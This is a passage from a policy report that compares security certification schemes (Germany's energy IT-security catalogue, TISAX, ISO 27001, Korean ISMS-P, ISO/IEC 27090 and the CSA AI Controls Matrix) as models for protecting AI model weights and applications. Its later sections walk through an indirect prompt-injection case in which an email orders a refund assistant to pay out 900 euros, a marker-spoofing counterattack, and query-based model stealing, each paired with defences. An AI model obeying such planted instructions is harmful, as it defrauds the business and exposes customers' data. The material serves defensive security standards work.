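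The 2015 catalogue also limited how far an operator could play down a risk. For any system needed for secure operation, the operator had to rate the possible damage as high by default and justify any other rating. The criteria included the share of the population affected, danger to life and the effects on other infrastructure. This matters for a small municipal utility, which might lose little revenue in a two-hour power cut that leaves thousands of people without heating. ISO/IEC 27001 alone would let the utility count mainly the lost revenue. A regulator could treat the theft of model weights in the same way, by requiring developers to rate the possible harm to the public as high unless they can justify a different rating.

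The scope is defined by function and covers all central and decentralised applications, systems and components needed for secure network operation. Bitkom and VKU point out that this is wider than a list of equipment such as "control centre", because it includes the people and outside companies the service depends on. They suggest starting from the network structure plan and asking whether the network, or anything else already in scope, could work without each item.

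Suppose the municipal utility has a control room, forty substations and a contractor who repairs the control software over a remote connection. Under the guide, the utility would have to include a roadside substation in the scope if an intruder who broke into it could reach the control network from there, even if the equipment uses a manufacturer's proprietary protocol. The risk assessment has to cover access by the contractor and even by the cleaners. If the utility leaves something out of the scope, it must give its reasons and describe the interface with whoever is responsible for that part's security.

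The same method would suit weight protection. A rule could cover every system that stores or processes frontier weights, and every system from which someone could reach them. A developer could then no longer certify only the service it sells and leave out the research cluster. Its auditors would still have to decide how far the connections extend, but they would apply a public rule.

The catalogue is much less specific about how strong the defences must be. It starts from a high damage rating and requires some measures, but it doesn't specify what kind of attacker every network must be able to stop. Two utilities with the same scope could still end up with quite different protection.

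### Certificates and auditors of its own

Operators receive a certificate "on the basis of" ISO/IEC 27001. The German regulator developed this certificate with DAkkS, the national accreditation body, so that auditors also check the requirements in the regulator's own catalogue. This avoids the limit on a cloud provider's certificate, which can mention ISO/IEC 27017 only with a note that nobody assessed conformity with it.

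It also restricted the proof it accepts. Operators of other critical infrastructure could rely on security audits, inspections or certificates, but TÜV Saarland's *IT security*, a certifier's guide to the scheme, explains that energy network operators need a certificate and an audit every year. The auditors must meet the usual requirements of ISO/IEC 27006 and complete a training course that the regulator recognises, according to GUTcert, a certification body that offers such a course.

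Weight protection would also need specially trained auditors, because an auditor who is good at checking an office network may know little about a training cluster. But there are hundreds of energy network operators and only a few frontier developers, so it would be harder to keep these auditors in work, and each would depend on a handful of clients.

### The 2025 law and the unfinished catalogue

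On 6 December 2025, the duties moved from section 11 to section 5c of the Energy Industry Act, when Germany's law implementing NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, came into force, according to TÜV NORD's customer leaflet *Zusammenfassung der Gesetzesänderung im Energiewirtschaftsbereich*. The new section also covers providers of digital energy services, such as companies that pool many small generators and control them remotely. According to *Cybersicherheit im Energiesektor* (2025), an article written while the law was still a plan, the statute itself would set minimum contents for the catalogue.

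The regulator began revising the catalogues before the law passed. Bundesnetzagentur's *Update to cyber security requirements in the energy sector* (2025) describes drafts, published in May 2025, that combined the two catalogues and brought them closer to the process in ISO/IEC 27001. TÜV Austria's *IT security catalogs reloaded* (2025) expected the final versions that autumn and further changes once the law was in force. VKU (2025) objected that revising the catalogues before the new law was needless bureaucracy. TÜV NORD's leaflet partly supports this objection, since it shows that the regulator was still working on the new catalogue after the law had taken effect. Until the new catalogue is published, the regulator accepts audits under the old ones.

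The time allowed for the change is also uncertain. GUTcert's *Überarbeitung der IT-Sicherheitskataloge (IT-SiKat)* (2025) reports that the drafts allow 18-month transition periods, while TÜV NORD says operators of critical installations must supply a certificate within six months of the new catalogue's publication. VKU understood that the new catalogues would apply from 1 January 2027. Statkraft (2025), which runs power plants, asked the regulator to clarify which certificates it wanted, under what conditions and from whom.

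Some of the delay comes from ISO. When SC 27 revised ISO/IEC 27002 in 2022, the German catalogues still relied on an energy extension that followed the old list of controls. In *Creation of a mapping for the standard DIN EN ISO/IEC 27019:2020*, the security company secunet describes a table it made to match the extension to the new list. The German version of the new extension came out only in March 2026, four years after the new ISO/IEC 27002. Before then, VKU had complained that each company would have to translate an English text itself.

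Industry objects mainly to the range of companies that have to comply. BDEW, the energy industry association, argued that an earlier draft of the law would cover companies whose main business has nothing to do with energy. A furniture maker with 300 employees and a large solar roof that feeds the public grid might need an expensive certificate, even though a failure of its panels would barely affect the grid. BDEW also wanted office computers excluded.

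The law still reaches beyond critical installations. The solar industry association BSW's *FAQ zu NIS-2 und KRITIS-Dachgesetz im Energiesektor* (2026) says it covers all network operators, as well as plant operators and digital energy services that count as "important" or "especially important" entities. A company can count as important with 50 employees, whereas a generating plant normally counts as critical only at 104 megawatts. TÜV NORD ties the six-month deadline to critical installations, which would partly meet BDEW's objection, but BSW says everyone the section covers must prove compliance. Fines can reach 10 million euros or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

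The case for leaving out office computers is weaker, because an intruder may use an office network to reach a control system. The complaint about cost is fairer, because the regulator caps what network operators may earn, and VKU argued in 2015 that they could recover the cost of complying with the catalogue only after a long delay. A frontier developer sets its own prices, so it would not have this problem.

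### TISAX: the customer chooses the test

Car makers share drawings, software and unreleased parts with thousands of suppliers. Each car maker used to check its suppliers' security separately, so a supplier with five customers could face five similar audits. In 2017 the VDA, Germany's car industry association, introduced a common scheme called TISAX (Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange). The ENX Association, an organisation of car makers, suppliers and industry bodies, runs the scheme and approves the companies that assess suppliers. No law requires TISAX, but a supplier may lose a contract without it.

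Assessors use a questionnaire from the VDA that draws heavily on ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002. It has separate parts for information security, prototype protection and data protection. Assessors rate how well established each practice is on a scale from 0 to 5, usually with a target of 3. Scores above the target don't raise the overall result, so a supplier cannot make up for weak access control with excellent backups.

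The questionnaire also contains requirements marked "must", and adds more for information that needs high or very high protection. A supplier cannot omit a "must" requirement by accepting the risk, so TISAX, unlike ISO/IEC 27001, sets a minimum.

There are three assessment levels. Level 1 is a self-assessment, which earns no TISAX label. At level 2 an assessor checks whether the supplier's self-assessment is plausible, reviews evidence and interviews staff, usually by video. At level 3 the assessor visits and verifies the practices in depth. Version 6 of the questionnaire, introduced in 2024, led to these labels:

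| Part | Labels | Assessment level |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Confidential, High Availability | 2 |
| Information security | Strictly Confidential, Very High Availability | 3 |
| Prototype protection | Proto Parts, Proto Vehicles, Test Vehicles, Proto Events | 3 |
| Data protection | Data | 2 |
| Data protection | Special Data | 3 |

Suppose a seat maker receives secret drawings of a new car and builds seats for the prototype. Its customer might ask for the Strictly Confidential and Proto Parts labels. The seat maker doesn't need the Test Vehicles label if it never drives the car, or a data protection label if it handles no personal data for the customer. If another customer later wants a higher level of availability, the seat maker can add the label for it.

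ENX also supplies a standard scope description that covers the processes and resources at each listed site that handle the car makers' information. The supplier lists the sites, but it cannot easily leave out an inconvenient department at one of them.

Labels normally last three years, without the yearly surveillance audits that ISO 27001 certification involves, so a supplier's security could decline for some time before an assessor returned. The assessment is also a considerable expense for small suppliers. The usual answer, that one assessment replaces several, is persuasive only for suppliers with several customers.

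### Prototypes and model weights

Prototype protection is the closest thing in these schemes to protecting AI model weights. It guards something secret and valuable that several companies handle. The requirements cover fences, screens against onlookers, alarms, visitors, confidentiality agreements, subcontractors, and cameras and phones. A supplier that works for competing car makers has to keep their projects separate. Further rules cover transport, photo shoots and disguising cars on public roads.

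A data centre that holds frontier weights needs many of the same measures, including guarded rooms, control of visitors' devices and checks on subcontractors. TISAX's separate part on prototypes is also a useful model, because suppliers that never see a prototype can skip it. The retailer with the refund assistant could likewise skip a part on model weights.

The first problem with the comparison is that the attackers differ. Prototype rules are well suited to guarding against photographers, curious visitors, careless employees and competitors, but screens and camera bans would do little to stop an intelligence service that had recruited one of the engineers. TISAX bases its protection needs on how much damage a leak would do, whereas RAND's security levels for model weights are based on the attacker's skill.

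A thief also gains more from copying a model's weights than from photographing a hidden car. The photograph reveals the car's shape, but a competitor would still need years and a factory to build it, whereas a copy of the weights is the working model. The car's appearance stops being secret when the manufacturer presents it, but a developer may need to protect a model's weights long after releasing the product that uses them.

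The two cases also differ in who demands the protection. A car maker loses money when a supplier leaks its design, so it has good reason to require a strict label from its suppliers. A frontier developer could require the same of the cloud operators, data centres and contractors that handle its weights. But the developer owns the weights, so no customer has the same stake in how well the developer itself protects them. A large buyer, such as a defence ministry, might insist on an assessment, but mainly to protect its own interests. The German energy regulator is the better model for addressing harm to the wider public.

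## Whether ISO 27001 certification goes with fewer breaches

Germany's energy regulator required network operators to get certified to ISO/IEC 27001 on the assumption that a well-run information security management system leads to better security. Anyone who builds an AI standard on ISO/IEC 27001 would be making the same assumption, which researchers have rarely tested. Most have studied why companies adopt the standard or how investors react when they do. The few figures on breaches don't show that certification reduces breaches, but the figures are too weak to rule it out.

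### A survey that asked about incidents

The most direct evidence comes from an online survey of German organisations that began in autumn 2019. Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, analysed 180 responses. Fifty-three of the organisations had adopted ISO/IEC 27001, 20 with a certificate and 33 without. Respondents were asked whether their organisation had experienced an incident that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information.

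Mirtsch concludes that adopters had suffered fewer breaches. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, repeat this conclusion in their review of earlier research and apply it to certified organisations. But the survey's own figures point the other way:

| Had an incident? | Adopters (53) | Other organisations (127) |
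|---|---|---|
| Yes | 16 (30%) | 28 (22%) |
| No | 18 (34%) | 72 (57%) |
| Don't know | 8 (15%) | 19 (15%) |
| No answer | 11 (21%) | 8 (6%) |

The right-hand column is Mirtsch's total for all 180 organisations minus the adopters. With samples this small, the gap between 30 and 22 percent could easily be chance, so the table isn't good evidence that adoption leads to more incidents. It also doesn't show that adopters had fewer incidents. Because it combines the 20 certified adopters with the 33 uncertified ones, we can't tell from it whether certification made a difference. Some of the incidents may have happened before the organisation adopted the standard.

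Two other attempts start from lists of large breaches. The certification business PECB claims in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* that certified companies escaped the worst breaches of those years. Even if true, this is weak evidence that certification protects companies, because by PECB's own count only about 24,000 companies worldwide were certified in 2014. If one large company in 50 held a certificate, and the certificate gave no protection, a list of 20 breaches would still include no certified company about two times in three.

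In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. This method can help identify the controls that matter most, and Pandey picks out access control, operations security and supplier relations. But because the sample includes only breaches, it can't show how often certified companies avoid them.

### Why certified companies can look better or worse than they are

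Companies that get certified already differ from those that don't. Mirtsch, Kinne and Blind found that larger and more innovative German firms were more likely to be certified, and that almost half of the certified firms were in information and communications technology. In the 2019 survey, about 45 percent of adopters had more than 1,000 employees, compared with 35 percent of the other organisations. A large technology company has more to steal and more employees whom attackers can trick, so it may suffer more breaches than a small manufacturer even if its security is better.

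Comparing breach rates can also make certification look more effective than it is. Özmen and colleagues report that certification typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than 50,000 euros. It costs less for a company that already meets most of the requirements, so companies with good security have more reason to apply, and they would probably have had fewer breaches even without certification.

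Certified companies may also detect more of their breaches, because ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to monitor their security and Annex A includes controls on logging. If a group of 100 certified companies and a group of 100 uncertified ones each had 20 breaches, but the certified companies noticed 15 of theirs and the others noticed 5, a survey would find three times as many breaches in the certified group.

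Companies also don't report many of the breaches they notice. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is between 3 and 30 times the reported number. These estimates are old and extremely rough, but even the lowest would mean that most breaches go unreported. The paper adds that state-sponsored hackers often use methods that current technology cannot detect. Breach statistics are therefore likely to be least reliable for these attackers, who matter most for protecting model weights. Theft of weights can also be hard to notice because copying them leaves the original files in place.

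A researcher could avoid much of the selection problem by studying companies that were required to certify, such as Germany's energy network operators. The researcher could compare their incidents before and after the 2018 deadline with those of similar utilities that didn't have to certify. Better detection would still distort the result, but the comparison would be much fairer than one between companies that chose to certify and companies that didn't. Özmen and colleagues list no study of this kind.

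### What investors reward

Much more research exists on company performance. The usual method is an event study, which tests whether a company's share price rises more than the market's movement would predict when it announces a certificate. Özmen and colleagues summarise two early event studies, by Tejay and Shoraka and by Hsu and colleagues, which found no benefit. Two later studies found a gain: *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, by Deane and colleagues (2019), and a Korean study, *The Effect of Information Security Certification Announcement on the Market Value of Firms* (2016). *Information security and value creation*, by Podrecca, Culot and colleagues (2022), looked at financial performance over a longer period. The most recent study in the review, by Garg and colleagues, concerns share price crashes.

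| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tejay and Shoraka (2011) | 32 US companies | No significant effect on share prices |
| Hsu and colleagues (2016) | 25 certified European and US firms, compared with uncertified firms in the same sectors | No positive effect on share prices |
| Korean study (2016) | Korean firms that announced a security certificate | Market value up by about 0.5 percent around the announcement |
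| Deane and colleagues (2019) | 111 ISO 27001 announcements | Positive and significant share price reaction |
| Podrecca and colleagues (2022) | 143 US-listed companies | Higher profitability and labour productivity, and some gain in sales |
| Garg and colleagues (2025) | US-listed firms with and without breaches | Certification did not entirely prevent crashes, but may have improved the market's reaction to a breach |

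The evidence on sales is inconsistent. In an earlier paper, *Performance implications of ISO/IEC 27001 certification* (2021), Podrecca and colleagues found the same gains in profitability and productivity but no effect on sales.

None of these results measures security. A rise in the share price shows that investors think well of the certificate, and higher profits may come from contracts that require one. *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* describes an online experiment with 202 participants. A certificate from an independent body softened investors' reaction to a data breach, so the company benefited from its certificate even though its defences had failed.

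Wu, Liu and Niu, three master's students with a research grant from ISO, find a similar result for whole countries in *The impact of ISO/IEC 27001 certification on digital trade*. Countries with more certificates tend to have more digital trade, and the effect is stronger in developing countries. They call the certificate a "passport" to markets such as government and finance, where buyers often demand one. They are probably right, and this demand also helps to explain the growth in certificates, from 82,566 in 2023 to more than 96,700 according to a brochure by the certifier SGS (2025).

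### Better practice or a better reputation

A company can adopt ISO/IEC 27001 to change how it works, or do just enough to pass the audit and satisfy customers. The best evidence of real change is that many German adopters never sought a certificate. Mirtsch's survey included 33 uncertified organisations, three-quarters of which had no plans to certify. Since they had no certificate to show customers, they probably adopted the standard because they expected it to be useful internally or needed it to comply with the law.

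Both groups thought it had helped. Mirtsch asked adopters to rate possible benefits from 1 (does not apply) to 5 (fully applies):

| Benefit | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of breaches | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Better information security | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Better reputation | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Higher sales | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Only the differences in reputation and sales were statistically significant. This suggests that adopting the standard may improve security, while the certificate mainly brings in business. But at most 15 certified and 25 uncertified organisations answered each question, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference in security. Most respondents to the wider survey were quality managers, who had reason to think well of management systems.

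Customers and regulators influence which companies get certified. Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed 125 certified German companies. According to Özmen and colleagues, technology companies cared more about customer demand, market access and their image, while companies in other sectors mainly wanted to comply with the law. In a study of 128 countries between 2006 and 2017, Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind found signs that organisations use the certificate to signal good security, especially where regulation is less strict. The signal can be accurate, but certification becomes adoption for show when a company's daily practice no longer matches what the auditors saw.

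To study how companies use the certificate in Finland, Özmen and colleagues searched the websites of 97 very large technology firms in 2025 and found 35 with a certificate. Twenty-five of the 35 reported compulsory security training for staff, which suggests a change in practice, although a company's own website is weak evidence. Fifteen did little or nothing to publicise their security work, so they don't seem to have wanted the certificate for general publicity. Only 18 had put the certificate itself online, where a customer could check its scope. The study didn't measure breaches, which the firms rarely disclosed.

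### Two breaches outside the certified scope

Two well-documented breaches in South Korea occurred at companies certified under ISMS-P, a Korean security and privacy scheme. The law firm Shin & Kim describes ISMS-P as modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002, so the two cases are close parallels to ISO 27001 but not direct evidence about its certificates.

Hackers first entered the network of SK Telecom, a mobile operator, in August 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results*. They planted more malware in June 2022, and on 18 April 2025 they took data on 23.2 million users from the server that authenticates subscribers. The data included the secret keys on customers' SIM cards. The privacy regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won (about 97 million dollars) and told it to get ISMS-P certification for the affected networks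 and systems (MLex, 2025). The company's existing certificate seems not to have covered them.

SK Telecom lacked ordinary defences. It had stored the keys in plain text and neglected security updates. GRC Report's *South Korea's Privacy Regulator Hits SK Telecom with $99.9 Million Sanction* adds that the company had not installed basic antivirus protection and had ignored a flaw that had been public since 2016. Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 already has controls on cryptography, technical vulnerabilities and malware, so SK Telecom could have identified all these weaknesses without a new list of telecom controls. It needed to apply the existing controls to the servers that held its most sensitive data.

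The second case is KT, another mobile operator. PIPC (2026), the privacy regulator's account of its investigation, reports that the hackers copied login credentials from KT's femtocells, small base stations that improve reception indoors. They put the credentials on their own devices, got customers' phones to connect to those devices, and intercepted the codes that confirm mobile payments. The personal data of 16,647 subscribers leaked, and 368 of them lost about 240 million won in total. The hackers had access for almost a year.

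KT did have a system for authenticating femtocells, but it failed. Credentials stayed valid for ten years, the network accepted connections from foreign internet addresses, and some routes bypassed the management servers. KT's certificate covered some of its IT services but not the telecom network, and PIPC recommended extending it. It is therefore realistic to worry that a frontier developer will certify its API but leave out the cluster that trains its models.

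PIPC also found malware on 38 servers in KT's IT service network, but does not specify whether these belonged to the certified services. KT had known about infected servers since March 2024 but had not reported them. In April 2025, KT deleted the logs from ten servers while investigators were looking into a breach at another operator. Anyone counting breaches from public reports in 2024 would have listed KT as a certified company with no breach. Researchers could have made the same mistake with SK Telecom for more than three years.

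### Paper compliance and audit quality

In April 2026, Korean regulators announced a reform of the certification scheme that the law firm Shin & Kim says addresses "the gap between paper compliance and actual security". Another law firm, Yulchon, writes in *ISMS/ISMS-P Reform in Korea* (2026) that the government wants to replace one-off document inspections with continuous monitoring of how companies actually operate. Asia Business Daily reported plans to introduce continuous inspections and stricter grounds for revoking certificates in the second half of 2026, and to make ISMS-P certification compulsory in 2027.

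The telecom breaches are better evidence of narrow scope than of careless auditing. An auditor who examined SK Telecom's subscriber server should have noticed the plain-text keys and years of missing updates, but the server was outside the certification's scope, so auditors had no duty to examine it. More frequent inspections of the certified systems would not have helped. Extending the scope, as PIPC asked both companies to do, addresses the problem more directly.

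A Korean lawmaker has made a stronger accusation about audit quality. Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy* cites the lawmaker's figures, in which damage at certified companies rose 16-fold from one presidency to the next. The article links the rise in hacking to a simplified certification that kept on-site inspections to a minimum. But the article also says the 16-fold rise had already happened while the government was still pushing for the simplified system. The increase could also partly reflect more companies being certified. The lawmaker's party opposed that government.

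### No study of the extensions

No study appears to isolate the effect of an extension such as ISO/IEC 27017 or ISO/IEC 27701 on breaches. Özmen and colleagues name none in their review, and they describe ISO/IEC 27001 as the only standard in its family that organisations can be certified against, which overlooks ISO/IEC 27701, the privacy standard.

To measure what ISO/IEC 27017 adds, a researcher would have to compare cloud providers that use it with others that hold only an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The providers that take on additional controls may well be more careful already, so this comparison would have the same selection problem. ISO/IEC 27701 is now a standalone standard, so once enough companies hold only that privacy certificate, researchers could compare their privacy breaches with those of companies that also hold ISO/IEC 27001, and find out whether the security certificate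 makes a difference.

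## AI application security: ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO has no extension of ISO/IEC 27001 for AI application security, but two existing texts contain most of the material for one. ISO/IEC 27090 is SC 27's guidance on attacks against AI systems. The AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry group that helped revise the cloud extension. Both texts also cover model theft, and both would need substantial rewriting before an auditor could certify an organization against them as part of ISO 27001.

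### What ISO/IEC 27090 contains

SC 27 began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and ISO and IEC published it on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, including the retailer with the refund assistant and the developer of the assistant's underlying model.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) outlines the standard's contents. Clause 5 covers how information security applies to AI, clause 6 covers the types of attack, and clause 7 covers the mitigations and how they interact. Annex A matches attacks to the assets at risk and to stages in a system's life. Annex B describes AI versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data.

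ISO/IEC 27090 covers at least a dozen attacks, including data poisoning, evasion (misleading a model with carefully crafted inputs), model inversion, model stealing and prompt injection. Each gets about a page describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it.

Some of the source material for ISO/IEC 27090 is free in the AI Exchange, an open collection of AI threats and controls. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes guidance on software security, runs the collection and reports that it contributed 70 pages to the standard. SC 27 probably condensed them heavily, given how little space each attack gets.

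### Two attacks, from description to defence

The retailer can work through prompt injection in the same order as an entry in the standard, starting with a description of the attack. *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft AI security standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, distinguishes two kinds. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives instructions straight to the AI system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in data that the system processes later. The fraudster's attack is indirect because the order to refund 900 euros is in an email that the assistant reads as evidence for a claim.

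The fraudster could seek more refunds by sending the same email from a hundred addresses, or could change the instruction so that the assistant reveals another customer's order history.

The retailer needs good records to detect the attack. OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends logging who used a model and when, together with the inputs and outputs, and looking for suspicious content or unusually frequent use. A run of refunds for the same amount would be a warning sign. To make the attack less likely to work, the retailer could filter incoming emails and mark their contents as data. It could also limit the loss from a successful attack by capping the refunds the assistant can approve and having a person approve anything larger.

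Clause 7 covers how these measures can conflict. A complete log of customers' emails would help the retailer spot fraud, but it would also give an intruder a second copy to steal.

Model stealing is harder to describe because thieves can use different methods. According to IsecT, the entry concerns the intellectual property in a trained system, including the model, its training data and its prompts. OWASP sorts attacks by how and where they take place, so model theft appears in three parts of its overview. In one, the thief breaks into a live system and takes the model's parameters. A thief can also query the model through its public interface and train an imitation on the answers.

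Suppose a competitor needs two million answers to build a useful imitation of a developer's model. If the developer limits each account to 1,000 questions a day, collecting the answers would take more than five years with one account but only 20 days with a hundred. The developer therefore also has to look for groups of accounts whose questions follow a common pattern. Neither measure would stop someone from copying the weight files off a server, so the developer also needs access controls, network defences and staff vetting.

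### Guidance for the AI part only

ISO's abstract for ISO/IEC 27090, which IsecT reproduces, states that "established cybersecurity practices remain essential". The standard focuses on what is specific to AI and relies on ordinary security standards for the rest.

Organizations can't be certified against ISO/IEC 27090 because it is guidance and contains no requirements for an auditor to check. Earlier drafts had "Guidance for" in the English title. The published title omits those words, but the German title of ISO/IEC's final draft (2026) still includes the word *Leitfaden* (guide). ISO/IEC 27091, a draft companion on privacy risks in AI, is also guidance.

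The retailer can still take controls from ISO/IEC 27090, such as a cap on refunds, and list them in its Statement of Applicability. As with the cloud controls, auditors would then check that the cap is in place but not whether the retailer followed the rest of the standard's advice.

IsecT complains that ISO/IEC 27090 largely disregards accidents, design flaws and insiders. The complaint about accidents and flaws is not very strong, because ISO/IEC 42001 already covers AI systems that go wrong without an attacker. The omission of insiders matters more, since an employee with access to a model's weights could copy them without any AI-specific technique. But ISO/IEC 27002 has controls on staff and access, so a company that used it alongside ISO/IEC 27090 would have some protection.

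IsecT's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post about the final draft, makes the more serious criticism that the standard underrepresents harm outside the organisation that owns the AI system. If a prompt injection makes a retailer's assistant reveal customers' home addresses, the customers may suffer more than the retailer. An extension could correct this by requiring companies to assess harm to the people their AI systems affect, as SC 27's 2019 privacy extension did for the people in a company's records.

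### One catalogue for five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance released the AI Controls Matrix in 2025 and has since revised it. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the new version has 247 controls in 18 domains, four more controls than the first. It incorporates the Alliance's existing cloud catalogue, so it covers data centres, staff and encryption keys as well as AI. Its one new domain, Model Security, has 13 controls.

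The matrix divides the work among five roles:

- A model provider trains and distributes models.
- An application provider builds products on them.
- An orchestrated service provider connects models, tools and other services.
- A cloud service provider supplies the computing infrastructure.
- An AI customer uses the result.

One company can have several roles. The retailer is an AI customer if it buys the refund assistant from a software firm, and it is also an application provider if it builds the assistant itself.

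Some controls in the matrix apply only to certain roles. MDS-07, on hardening a model against attack, applies to the model provider because it requires access to the weights. MDS-12, on assessing the risks of open models, applies to the companies that use such models, and model providers are exempt. The matrix suits the chain of companies behind an AI product much better than the cloud extension does, because the extension has only two columns, for customer and provider.

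### How one control changes with the role

Control AIS-15, on prompt differentiation, addresses prompt injection most directly. It calls for mechanisms that enable a model to "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". System instructions are the standing instructions a company gives its AI product, such as a retailer's refund policy.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) assign the main technical work to the developer, who should build markers and tags into the model's input format and use standard templates so that the model gives each instruction the right priority. If this works, the model will treat the line about 900 euros as part of the email and won't follow it as an instruction.

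The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* give the software firm the smaller task of tagging what users enter in its interface and passing it on in a clear format. If the firm pastes the customer's email into the same block of text as the refund policy, the developer's markers will be of little use.

In orchestrated systems, the difficulty is keeping the tags intact. One model might summarise each email and pass the summary to a second model, which decides on the refund. If the summary includes the fraudster's instruction without a tag, the second model may treat it as an order from a trusted part of the system. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* therefore recommend tagging inputs passed between components.

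The retailer, as a customer, doesn't build any of this. Under the *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, it should check its suppliers' mechanisms through audits or requests for documents, and assess the risk of prompt injection before adopting the product. A small shop can't audit a large developer, so it will usually have to rely on documents. It should ask for test results, because a description of the markers won't show how often they fail.

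This division gives each company in the chain a definite task, but the guidance on how to do it is thin. Most of the text under AIS-15 is six paragraphs on policies, oversight, documentation, reviews, training and quality control, repeated in all four guidelines. The part written for each role is only a few sentences long and doesn't address the obvious counterattack, in which a fraudster who knows the marker types it into the email to make the next line look like a system instruction. To prevent this, the software firm would have to strip the marker from incoming text or use a different one each time.

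Another control, AIS-09, covers input validation. Its examples for application providers are mainly older web attacks, such as hiding database commands in a form. A software firm that relied on those examples to filter its inputs could still let the fraudster's email through.

### Model theft in the matrix

Bregkou lists the protection of model weights among the subjects of the Model Security domain, but several of the domain's controls have other purposes. Under MDS-08, a developer regularly compares digital fingerprints of its model files to find unauthorised changes. Under MDS-09, it signs the files so that others can verify where they came from. Both controls help against tampering, but neither would reveal a theft, because copying a file does not change the original.

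The model providers' guidelines also mention model theft elsewhere, as something that security for the public interface should prevent and as a category of incident to plan for. Companies need both measures, but neither is designed to keep intelligence services out of a data centre.

Some of the general advice could make weights harder to protect. The guidelines under control BCR-03 recommend permanent snapshots of trained models "with complete parameter sets" to help companies recover from disruptions, but each snapshot is another copy that a thief could take. This is sensible for a firm with a small model of its own, but a frontier developer might rather risk losing a few weeks of training than keep extra copies.

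### How STAR for AI uses ISO certificates

On 23 October 2025, the Alliance also launched STAR for AI, an assurance scheme based on the matrix (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At level 1, a company answers a questionnaire, now 320 questions long, about its controls and publishes the answers in a public registry. It can add a badge by having software score the answers, but no outside auditor is involved.

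Level 2 followed on 20 November. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, a company needed an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score. Microsoft announced the same day that it was one of the first to qualify (Vaiti, 2025, *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*). In this first version, auditors examined the AI management system, but the assurance on the matrix's own controls came from the company's questionnaire answers and their automated score.

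The scheme has since become more demanding. In March 2026 the Alliance published its *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which supplement ISO's rules for auditors of security and AI management systems. Certification bodies now assess the matrix's controls as part of an ISO audit. They also use a maturity model from the *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) to score how well a company manages the controls. A high score is evidence of good management, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the controls would stop.

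A company no longer needs ISO/IEC 42001 to reach level 2 of STAR for AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes one route that extends an existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and another based on SOC 2, the American audit scheme. For the ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 routes, the auditor has to submit the result to the registry, according to the Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026).

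The ISO 27001 route to STAR for AI is already close to an extension for AI security. It assesses AI controls that an ISO 27001 certificate could mention only as a list used for comparison. But it is a private scheme, and the Cloud Security Alliance describes it as extending the scope of a company's management system. A developer whose information security management system excludes its research cluster could therefore probably exclude the cluster from STAR for AI too.

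The Cloud Security Alliance says that ISO/IEC 42001 covers much of the matrix. In Bregkou's comparison, 145 of the 247 controls have no gap, 97 have a partial gap and only 5 have a full gap. These figures seem generous, because ISO/IEC 42001 has only 38 controls and contains very little about security. The comparison probably counts broad requirements as covering specific controls. In an earlier announcement, the Alliance said that controls from ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 might close some of the partial gaps.

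The Cloud Security Alliance is also adding a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the matrix. The annex will cover large-scale, irreversible harm, including scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. The Alliance scheduled the work in four phases from June 2026 to December 2027.

### Rewriting the texts as an extension

ISO/IEC 27090 and the AI Controls Matrix would need different kinds of rewriting. ISO/IEC 27090 has an entry for each attack, whereas ISO/IEC 27002 has one for each control. Logging, for example, helps against both prompt injection and model stealing, so a committee would have to collect the advice on it from several entries into one numbered control. Companies could then compare their own controls with the new list, as they do with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

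The matrix already consists of controls, worded much like requirements. Its main problem is overlap with ISO/IEC 27002. Bregkou's comparison with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, indicates how much a committee could cut. AIUC-1 leaves general security to ISO 27001 and similar schemes, and 97 of the matrix's controls have no counterpart in it for that reason. They cover subjects such as physical security, staff and business continuity. Removing them would leave 150, many of which probably also overlap with ISO/IEC 27002.

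A committee would also have to tighten the language. Under AIS-09, a company must validate, filter, modify or block inputs "as necessary" and according to its own policies, so an auditor would have little basis to fault a company whose policy was to block nothing. Splitting the control into separate duties would at least show which ones the company had adopted.

Even a well-written control would be optional, so anything that every company must do would have to be a requirement. An extension for application security might look like this:

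| Part of the extension | What it would mean for the refund assistant | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
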